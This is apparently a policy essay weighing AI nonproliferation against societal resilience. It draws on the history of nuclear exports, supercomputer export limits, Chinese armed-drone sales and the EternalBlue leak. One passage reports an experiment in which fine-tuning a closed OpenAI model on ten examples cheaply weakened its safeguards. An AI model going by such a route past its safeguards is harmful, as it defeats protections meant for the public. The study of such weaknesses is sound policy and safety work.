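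Hendrycks and his coauthors propose to do this by tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft, and building in safeguards that make models harder to misuse. All three measures reduce n in the first formula. The paper treats rivalry between great powers separately.

Toner accepts the account of the danger but not the conclusion. Her reason is that any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, even as the frontier gets more expensive. A terrorist needs only a model good enough for a particular attack. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors in that world would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

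Toner suggests treating the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available one as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build the capacity to make vaccines quickly. She offers these as a nonexpert's examples and says the right measures would come from specialists. Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts let preparation start sooner.

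In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that because rivals can match the leading models within months, a government that wanted to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to hosted ones. It would need more such powers as technology advanced. They also call nonproliferation brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be greater in a society that had not prepared. Resilience, by contrast, spreads defenses across many institutions.

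*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research, including whistleblowers, inspectors inside companies, sting operations and lie detectors, which suggests how intrusive strict control could become. Scher cites a finding that about half the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. However, researchers need much larger clusters to confirm that a new method works at scale, and those are easier to find. Scher's goal of halting work toward superintelligence is also broader than keeping dangerous models from hackers and terrorists.

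Restrictions may also make AI use harder to monitor. Gomes argues that without a supervised alternative, people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved software. He cites a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. The survey is evidence that such bans are hard to enforce, but not that they increase the risk of catastrophe. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Keeping weights private therefore offers less protection if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model.

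### How far the two sides agree

Defenders of restriction can reply that a few months is not enough time to prepare. The measured lags for cyber capabilities are between four and seven months, while new vaccine factories or safer hospital networks could take years. If organizations install a new protection at a steady rate and need two years on average, 22 percent of them would be ready after a six-month buffer. Another year of delay would raise that to 53 percent, but it would achieve nothing if nobody started preparing.

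In some fields, defenders may not catch up no matter how much time they have. Pilz and colleagues want governments to act early and develop ways to restrict the spread of capabilities that greatly favor the attacker, which may include some in biotechnology.

Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in defenses outside AI. A biological attack takes materials and laboratory skill as well as a model, so governments can screen orders and track dangerous materials whoever the attacker is. In cybersecurity, they point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws faster than people can. Anyone could use these tools, and defenders gained a great deal from them because they had better access to their own systems. This precedent is weaker for an AI agent that also carries out the attack, since the earlier tools found flaws and left the rest to a person.

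They also admit that the change will be rough. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are already poorly defended, and resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. They think restriction attracts politicians partly because a president can order it alone and the costs fall on AI companies. Toner similarly warns that if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances".

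The practical disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. It concerns restrictions meant to last indefinitely, and how much surveillance governments should accept to enforce them. Toner supports keeping the strongest models private for months or years, and reports that many advocates of nonproliferation turn out to want delays of only a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. None of this settles how to control AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, a danger to which Toner says her argument does not apply.

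### What each position means for exports

A strict nonproliferation policy would allow far fewer of the current exports. It would exclude packages built around open-weight models with hazardous abilities and require foreign owners of large clusters to accept limits on what they train. The published terms of the Qatar deal contain no such limit. The policy would also need China's cooperation, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by members of the American and Chinese delegations to a long-running unofficial dialogue, discusses whether the two governments could act together against misuse by non-state groups. The unilateralist's curse suggests why an agreement between the two governments would not be enough if a third country's developers could publish comparable models.

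Some critics of indefinite nonproliferation do not favor selling chips freely. Toner calls export controls useless for stopping someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but a more realistic way to limit who can build the enormous clusters needed for frontier training. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, she described the reported sale of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates as "an unbelievable amount of computing power". She also rejected the claim that China would supply the same chips if America refused. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, though they think the controls do much less to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

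A policy of resilience depends more on how the buyer protects itself than on how many chips it gets. The American export program already requires each full package to include security for its models and systems. A government seeking resilience could go further and tie large sales to better protection of the buyer's hospitals and power grid, or to screening of DNA orders. Without such conditions, exports could put AI into more institutions that attackers can reach, while making none of them safer.

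Exported chips can also help defenders use models they can already download. Few hospitals or small security agencies own the 64 or more AI chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. When Commey allowed for delays between downloading a model and using it, publishing it immediately with safeguards was better than giving defenders early access only if defenders started using it before sophisticated adversaries did. Exported chips could help a foreign cyber-defense agency start sooner, while diverted chips would help the adversaries.

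An export shortens the adaptation buffer, the time others have to prepare, only if it leads to an earlier public release or gives a dangerous actor the capability before that release. If an open-weight model usually matches a leading model within four to seven months, a cluster in the Gulf that could train a similar model two years later does not change the buffer. Exporting chips to Chinese developers could shorten it for everyone, because they usually release the matching open-weight model.

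That would change if the Chinese companies stopped publishing. The buffer would then last until another developer reached the same ability and decided to release it, and exported clusters would increase the number of developers who might do so. In the example with a true value of −1, going from four possible publishers to ten raises the chance of a harmful release from 50 to 82 percent, even if all ten mean well.

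## Nuclear exports and the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for promoting a hazardous technology worldwide. From the 1950s, the United States and other governments sold reactors, fuel and training abroad, knowing that some of it could help buyers build bombs. Far more countries received nuclear help than ever tried to make weapons, but political scientists who have compared buyers with other countries disagree about whether the help made an attempt more likely.

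### From Atoms for Peace to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers share atomic technology for medicine, farming and electricity. Under its Atoms for Peace program, the United States trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors. Buyers promised peaceful use and, over time, accepted safeguards, meaning inspections and strict accounts of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took over most of the safeguards work.

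American officials already knew that nuclear exports could help spread weapons. Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a 1946 government report concluded that atomic weapons and atomic power needed the same industry and technology. Officials also expected exports to bring influence, and a 1957 National Security Council report argued that American preeminence in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. The present argument for selling American AI is similar.

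A reactor alone is not enough to make a bomb. Reactors turn part of their uranium fuel into plutonium, but the owner must chemically separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing, before it can go into a weapon. The other route is enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most readily. Most power reactors need slightly enriched uranium, and a country that can enrich uranium for reactors can also make the highly enriched uranium used in bombs.

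India made the plutonium for a nuclear test in a reactor it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. Canada supplied the research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to slow the neutrons inside it. India built a reprocessing plant, separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and exploded a device in May 1974, calling the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members ask buyers for IAEA safeguards and a commitment to peaceful use. During the 1970s the United States also opposed sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller judges that in every case the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or tightening the safeguards. A 1978 American law barred nuclear exports to countries that refused safeguards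 on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992, 39 years after Eisenhower's speech.

### Khan's network

Controls on open sales do little against theft and secret trade. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to a European enrichment company. He took the company's designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment program. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) reports that China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. From 1987 to 2002 Pakistan, with Khan's help, passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

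Pakistan's government blamed Khan alone. Kroenig calls the transfers state-sponsored, because heads of state and army chiefs supported them. Either way, the Europeans who had developed the centrifuges had lost control of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), introducing a discussion with Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright, observed that countries and groups seeking nuclear weapons usually get help from other states, firms and illicit networks.

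Libya received a weapon design and enrichment equipment but never made a bomb, and it agreed to give up its program in 2003. Kroenig cites the political scientist Alexander Montgomery's argument that such buyers struggle because they lack the experience to run the equipment. A determined supplier can provide that experience too, as China did when its technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully working.

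### What each study counted as help

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, uses the broadest definition of nuclear assistance, which includes training scientists and supplying research reactors. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programs and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. He concludes that no kind of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof. The likely mechanism, which the physicist John Holdren described in 1983, is that a country that already has the know-how may build a bomb in response to a threat too small to justify starting from nothing.

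Kroenig counted only sensitive assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries received such assistance between 1945 and 2000. Using a hazard model with controls for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government, he estimated that sensitive assistance multiplied a country's chance of acquiring the bomb at any given time by about eight. His standard error implies a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 28. The multiple was 4.4 among countries already running weapons programs, and nearly 13 when he compared recipients only with similar non-recipients.

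Fuhrmann counts reactors among the dangerous exports, but Kroenig found that countries that had received foreign help to build a reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This was true in every model he tried, though the difference was statistically significant only in some. In 2010 Kroenig and three others replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues), an exchange in the journal that had published Fuhrmann's article.

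In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied technical aid from the IAEA. According to Miller, they found that countries were more likely to seek weapons if they received aid on the fuel cycle, the processes that make reactor fuel and deal with it after use. Miller also lists their work among studies that often found a surprisingly weak link between nuclear power and weapons.

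Miller's own study counts power reactors that were running or under construction. It covers about 6,200 country-years between 1954 and 2000, one for each country in each year. Countries with such a reactor began seeking the bomb in 0.51 percent of years, compared with 0.20 percent for the rest. These rates are based on only four new weapons programs in the countries with reactors and 11 in the others, so by a standard approximation, the true ratio of the first rate to the second could be anywhere from 0.8 to 8.

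After accounting for wealth and industry, Miller estimated that nuclear energy raised the odds of seeking a bomb by 40 percent, but the effect was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of nuclear energy was negative.

| Study | Help counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann, 2009 | Any agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation, 1950–2000 | More weapons programs and more successes, especially under threat |
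| Kroenig, 2009 | Weapon designs, weapons-grade material, enrichment and reprocessing, 1945–2000 | Chance of acquiring the bomb about eight times higher |
| Brown and Kaplow, 2014 | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | More pursuit of weapons |
| Miller, 2017 | Power reactors running or under construction, 1954–2000 | No clear effect on pursuit |

The definitions classify the same countries differently. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, a kind of help that Fuhrmann counts but Kroenig and Miller leave out of their main measures. Miller also points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a plant. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria), which Fuhrmann counts as recipients of help, are among the seven that Miller lists as having sought the bomb without an energy program. Miller lists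 only 17 countries that have sought the bomb since 1954, so how these five are classified could easily reverse a result.

Limited nuclear help may be more dangerous than a full nuclear power program, because it passes on know-how without the scrutiny that a large reactor attracts. Alternatively, these five governments may have signed the agreements because they already wanted weapons.

### Did the buyers already want the bomb?

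A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to seek nuclear help, so receiving help would tend to correlate with getting weapons even if the help made no difference. Many recipients do seem to have wanted weapons. Ten of the twelve on Kroenig's list, all but Algeria and Japan, also appear on Miller's list of 17 countries that sought the bomb.

Comparing only those 17 countries removes part of this bias. Of the ten that received sensitive help, four acquired the bomb: China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Of the seven that received no such help, three acquired it: France, India and South Africa. The success rates are almost the same, at 40 and 43 percent.

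This comparison does not refute Kroenig, whose 4.4-fold estimate for such countries also accounts for industry. France and South Africa had industries that Pakistan and North Korea lacked. Foreign help may have let weaker countries succeed about as often as stronger ones.

Kroenig's measure is crude, however, because it records only whether a country ever received sensitive help. Egypt counts as a recipient because of French help with reprocessing from 1980, although Kroenig's own history describes it as repeatedly failing to find a supplier. Pakistan, which received a Chinese bomb design, gets the same score. His result also depends on three successes within his period: China, Israel and Pakistan. If he drops any two of them, the effect is no longer statistically significant.

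Suppliers also choose their customers. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that strategic interests explain civilian nuclear cooperation far better than concern about proliferation. Kroenig's other work shows that states tend to give sensitive help to countries with which they share an enemy. Countries with dangerous enemies also have the most reason to want nuclear weapons. Kroenig controls for rivalry and matches recipients with similar countries, but he cannot match them on whether they secretly want nuclear weapons.

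The bias is probably strongest for the most sensitive items. Enrichment and reprocessing make little economic sense for a country with few reactors, so asking for them is often a sign that it wants weapons. A power plant has an obvious civilian use, and 28 countries with nuclear energy programs never sought the bomb. There is therefore fairly good evidence that power reactors had at most a modest effect. The statistical evidence that enrichment technology and weapon designs had a large effect is weaker, but the histories of Israel and Pakistan strongly support that conclusion.

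### Why reactor buyers rarely built bombs

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that it also creates political obstacles, because other governments watch the program closely and can hurt it with sanctions.

He tested the claim about scrutiny with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb. Analysts underestimated 15 percent of the programs in countries with power reactors and 52 percent of those in countries without them. But they were hardly more accurate about the countries with reactors, because they overestimated 48 percent of those programs and only 15 percent of the others. The sample may also be skewed, since governments choose which assessments to release.

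Countries seeking weapons also faced American sanctions more often if they had a nuclear energy program, in 29 percent of years compared with 9 percent for those without one. Sanctions threaten a nuclear industry because most reactors depend on imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the suppliers' group.

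Taiwan is the clearest example of how dependence on nuclear imports can give suppliers leverage over a weapons program. At a 1977 meeting, most Taiwanese officials favored accepting American demands about the nuclear program because they expected nuclear plants to produce half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons program in the same decade, under similar American and Canadian threats.

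Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a byproduct of generating electricity. But its reactors used American heavy water, and the cheaper alternative required American fuel that came with inspections. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage countries to choose it. These were friendly countries that cared about American opinion, and Miller says they show that his explanation is plausible but don't prove it.

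Pressure failed in other cases. France built its bomb before the United States had a firm policy against proliferation. South Africa expected sanctions to continue whatever it did, because they were also a response to apartheid. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and waived them when other foreign policy goals seemed more important. Buyers of AI chips could benefit from similar exceptions, as the United Arab Emirates may already have done.

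A government can also avoid scrutiny by keeping its program secret from the start. Miller cites research showing that a country with modest technical skills can build centrifuges itself, and that most countries that did so went undetected at the time. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend on a foreign reactor, but by 1991 Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

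### Kennedy's warning

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15 to 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four nations had them when he spoke, and only nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built some and dismantled them.

Some explanations concern demand. Countries with nuclear-armed allies have less need for their own bomb. In Kroenig's main model, such an alliance cut the chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by about 83 percent, although the estimate is only marginally significant. Many governments that could have built a weapon never wanted one. Japan's nuclear industry has opposed even considering a bomb, partly because it fears losing its supply of foreign uranium.

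Other explanations concern supply. In Kroenig's main model, countries above a threshold of industrial capacity were about 30 times as likely to acquire the bomb, which suggests that many others could not build one. Miller argues that fear of proliferation was partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to create the safeguards, sanctions and supplier rules that limited the number of nuclear-armed states. The United States strengthened its nonproliferation policy after China's test in 1964, and the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Countries that joined the treaty were less likely to acquire weapons in Kroenig's data, but governments that did not want a bomb also had the least reason not to join.

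These explanations overlap, and no comparison can fully separate them because every country after 1968 faced the same treaty and much the same suppliers. Miller's explanation matters most for AI policy because, if controls kept the number of nuclear states low, that number is no evidence that exports without controls would have been safe.

Kennedy's number was also too high because not every country that could build a bomb chose to. Forecasts about AI can be too high for the same reason, as far fewer developers have trained a model like GPT-4 than could afford to. But unlike a country that decides against building a bomb, a company that decides against training a model can still get a better one by downloading it.

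### Waltz and Sagan on more nuclear states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more nuclear states might make war less likely. He thought nuclear weapons make it so obvious how destructive a major war would be that even reckless leaders become cautious. In his view, a small force is enough to deter an attacker, who cannot be sure of destroying every weapon before one is used against its cities. Waltz favored a slow spread, which would give new nuclear states and their rivals time to adjust.

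Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied in a 1995 book he wrote with Waltz. He argued that armed forces and other large organizations, rather than perfectly rational leaders, control nuclear weapons. Officers may favor attacking a rival before it is ready, fail to protect their own weapons from a first strike, and follow routines that lead to accidents. Sagan thought the danger was greatest in new nuclear states with weak civilian control of the military. He also pointed to serious accidents and false alarms in the United States, which had far more money and experience than those states.

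Waltz and Sagan disagreed more about whether actual governments manage their weapons well enough for deterrence to work than about whether it works between well-run governments. The main evidence supports both views. No two nuclear states have fought a full-scale war, as Waltz expected. But in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, and the fighting killed hundreds of people. Waltz saw this as evidence that nuclear weapons keep a conflict small, while Sagan saw it as evidence that they do not prevent one.

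The number of pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war grows faster than the number of nuclear states. Four states form six pairs, nine form 36, and 25 would form 300. If every pair had the same small chance of nuclear war, that chance would have to fall by more than about five-sixths for the total risk to decrease as the number of states rose from four to nine. This calculation exaggerates the danger because some pairs, such as Britain and France, are very unlikely to fight.

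The period before a country has a working bomb may be especially dangerous, because rivals have a reason to attack while they still can. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which published Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that many of the nuclear programs that states attacked were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection, and offers this as evidence against Waltz's picture of stability. The overestimates that Miller found make the problem worse, since a government that exaggerates a rival's progress may strike a program that posed no immediate threat.

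Waltz's argument is hard to apply to AI. Deterrence requires knowing who attacked and being able to retaliate against something the attacker values. Investigators still cannot say with confidence who ran the automated attacks that Google described in November 2026, and a criminal gang has no cities to threaten. Sagan's argument applies more easily, because each additional organization that holds a dangerous system can mishandle it or have it stolen, even if it means no harm.

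### Reactors, chips and weights

Nuclear exporters could check what buyers did with the equipment and could stop supplying the fuel. AI exporters can do these things only in part.

| | Reactors and fuel | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping count | Inspectors weigh and measure the material | Sellers record shipments, but smugglers can move chips afterwards | Nobody can count the copies |
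| Signs of misuse | Enrichment or reprocessing that the power program does not need | Few, since training a dangerous model looks much like training any other | None on a private machine |
| Effect of a cutoff | The reactor stops when its fuel runs out | Installed chips keep working, but the buyer loses parts, updates and newer chips | None |
| Passing it on | Requires moving heavy equipment or radioactive material | Requires smuggling chips or renting them out remotely | Requires copying a file |

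Inspection of nuclear material works because the amount needed for a weapon is known and fixed. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a basic device. AI regulators have no such fixed amount for training compute, because the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling.

A buyer of AI chips, like a buyer of reactors, has a reason to keep its promises if it wants more from the few suppliers. Chip suppliers have less leverage, though, because most power reactors need new fuel every year or two, while installed chips can keep training models without new deliveries. An AI equivalent of nuclear safeguards would let outside inspectors check what the largest clusters train.

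Nuclear history also suggests that suppliers should set such conditions before they deliver the equipment. India's reactor was already running when the suppliers agreed on stricter rules, and those rules could not recover the plutonium. Miller cites studies warning that competition among suppliers can cause a "race to the bottom" in export standards, and American and Chinese AI companies now compete for many of the same customers. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found no significant evidence that new nuclear suppliers behaved differently from established ones. Still, China's transfers to Pakistan undid much of the effect of other suppliers' refusals.

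The distinction between sensitive and ordinary nuclear exports also applies to AI, and not only to chips. Hosted access to a model is most like buying electricity from someone else's reactor. A large cluster that the buyer controls is more like an enrichment plant, because the buyer can use it to make something the seller never supplied. But a cluster has many plausible commercial uses, unlike an enrichment plant in a country with few reactors, so buying a cluster reveals little about the buyer's intentions.

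Open weights have no close equivalent among nuclear exports. The nearest is a weapon design, which people can also copy and pass on. One such design went from China to Pakistan and then to Libya. But Libya could not use it without enriched uranium, and producing that took years of work and equipment that other governments could watch for. Someone with a downloaded model needs only computers and the skill to use it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take about six hours to download over a one-gigabit internet connection. The holder would still need a laboratory and materials, as Libya needed uranium, but only to make a biological weapon.

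The low rate at which countries sought nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how often people will misuse AI. Miller's data contain 15 new weapons programs in about 6,200 country-years, and each required a deliberate and costly decision by a government. Criminals needed no such decision to adopt ARTEX, a free hacking tool, and did so within months of its release.

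## How computers, armed drones, hacking tools and biological weapons spread

Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and that inspectors can weigh. Most dangerous technologies don't depend on such a material. High-performance computers, armed drones, hacking tools and biological weapons each resemble AI in a different way. Officials limited exports of high-performance computers, the forerunners of the chips Washington now controls, according to their speed. China sold armed drones while the United States held back. Hacking tools, like model weights, are easy to copy. A group with money, materials and published science can still lack what it needs to make biological weapons.

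### Computers and a limit that rose a thousandfold

Before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, almost all made by American firms, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress. Governments worried about these machines because they can simulate nuclear explosions and help design weapons. An alliance body called CoCom restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. From 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers, also coordinated their supercomputer sales to other countries.

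American regulators rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. They calculated the rating from the machine's specifications, mainly processor speed, and gave little weight to memory or the connections between parts. An exporter needed a license to sell a computer above a set rating. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country, under a tier system much like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. Western Europe and Japan faced no limit. China, Russia, India, Israel and about 46 other countries were in the third tier, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

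| Date of the change | Highest rating a civilian buyer in China or Russia could get without a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export limit rose 974-fold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials set it according to what people would soon be able to buy anywhere. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and the industry expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. Officials set the new limit just above that, at 28,000, and it lasted less than five months.

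Officials paid less attention to what the extra speed could do. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, cites a list of 172 military applications run on computers rated up to 28,000. Forty-seven had run on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that the August change opened to civilian buyers. The president's justification for the change mentioned only 22 applications and did not assess how any of them would affect American security.

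Buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. By early 2000 people had built clusters rated at about 70,000 from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit set that August. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. Scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO's auditors that a cluster is harder to run than to build, which is also true of AI clusters.

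GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes 17 computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, and Russia eventually moved the machines to a civilian computing center. American inspectors who visited buyers could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating, a problem that inspectors of exported AI chips also face. China refused such visits until 1998.

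GAO found that a 1995 Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments gave no evidence for its claim that computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control. Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls similar to America's, and GAO reported that American manufacturers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in third-tier countries. The argument that a rival would sell anyway was therefore weak for complete machines in the late 1990s. Mass-market parts undermined the controls more than foreign supercomputers did.

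A 1998 Department of Energy study concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons program most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. It also concluded that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. But the government did not systematically collect information on what foreign buyers did with their computers, and nobody measured the harm from these exports.

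Historians also disagree about whether the wider Cold War controls worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that such regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". McLoughlin and Fergusson point to the poor state of Soviet technology when the bloc collapsed, but central planning alone could have caused much of that.

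In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS with a measure that counted only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, multiplied by 0.9 for specialized vector processors and by 0.3 for ordinary ones. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), so exporters could ship a cluster of ordinary processors with a peak of 2.5 teraflops without a license. The bureau chose this limit partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. By September 2017 the limit had risen from 12.5 to 16 weighted teraflops (WorldECR 2017).

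The 2006 formula ignored calculations on short numbers because counting them overstated a machine's scientific value. Developers now train AI mostly with these calculations, so a formula written for nuclear simulation would badly underrate an AI chip. Regulators now use total processing performance, which includes them. The November 2026 rule on remote access also adds up the chips in a whole data center, which closes part of the gap that buyers exploited by linking machines into clusters.

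Lewis's *H200* compares the MTOPS limits with the current chip controls and points out that officials had to keep raising the limits to match what foreign buyers could get elsewhere. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the clusters of 2000 used the same processors as office computers, while the best AI chips come from a few factories. Ordinary machines will probably take longer to catch up this time, but the controls also weaken in much the same way as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

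### Armed drones and a seller who did not hold back

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Eighteen more countries obtained them by 2019, and 11 of the 18 bought them from China, as Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann report in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020). The United States exported armed drones to just one country in the same period.

The United States limited its exports of armed drones partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporters that took effect in 1987. Its strictest limits apply to missiles and drones that can carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometers. DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020) notes that the agreement does not bind China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said China hoped to fill the resulting gap in the market.

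In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), the same three political scientists analyze which countries pursued and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. They find that security threats such as terrorism explain only part of the pattern. From 1994 to 2010 a country's type of government had no significant effect on whether it pursued armed drones. From 2011 to 2019 nondemocracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into the market.

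The dates fit that explanation but do not prove it, because drones were also getting cheaper and several wars were creating demand. Chinese sales at most roughly doubled the number of holders. Without those sales, there would have been ten holders in 2019 instead of 21 if none of China's 11 customers could have found armed drones elsewhere. If all 11 could have bought from Israel or Turkey or built their own, the sales changed only the supplier.

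An earlier forecast, Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, found no "rampant" spread, partly because few countries could build advanced armed drones. Russia's prototype had crashed on takeoff, and France and Italy could not make their own. The forecast did not account for countries buying drones they could not build. Similarly, people can download capable AI models that they could not train.

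Buyers can also become suppliers. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a count by the research institute SIPRI that China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries over about a decade. Serbia and Pakistan said they would use their purchases to start their own programs. Horowitz concluded that "armed drone proliferation is inevitable because of Chinese exports". Turkey, a late entrant, supplied the drones that helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020.

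Horowitz and colleagues note that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out deadly drone attacks in Libya and Yemen, and that Turkey, Nigeria and Iraq used drones against armed groups at home. But much of the harm came from one of the original three holders, the United States, which had conducted thousands of strikes.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) advised Washington to loosen its limits on drone exports and sell to close partners that accepted conditions on use. In 2020 the Trump administration relaxed its interpretation of the missile agreement for slower drones. This history is the best evidence for the adoption-first claim that a rival will sell if America does not.

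China's armed drone exports support a narrower case for American sales than advocates sometimes make. If China would have supplied a buyer anyway, the same number of states end up with armed drones whether or not the United States sells. An American sale changes who has influence over the buyer, which makes the world safer only if the buyer would accept and keep to American conditions. The nondemocracies that turned to China may have been the least likely to do so.

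The drone precedent also depends on the rival supplier having enough to sell. It is therefore a better guide to the spread of Chinese AI models than to the spread of Chinese AI chips, which seemed scarce in 2025.

### Hacking tools that anyone could copy

The US National Security Agency developed an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret. Someone stole it, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it under the name EternalBlue. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. On 12 May attackers used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

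The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a second program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and cost companies around the world billions of dollars, and both governments blamed the Russian military. At first only one intelligence agency and whoever stole EternalBlue from it had the exploit, but now anyone with an internet connection could get it. After that, no export control or diplomatic pressure could reduce the number of holders.

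Defenders had about two months between Microsoft's fix and WannaCry, the kind of period that Toner calls an adaptation buffer. That was enough time to protect only the organizations that updated quickly. EternalBlue would stop working once every computer had the fix. Patches do less to contain a published AI model that finds software flaws, because it can look for new ones after the known ones are fixed.

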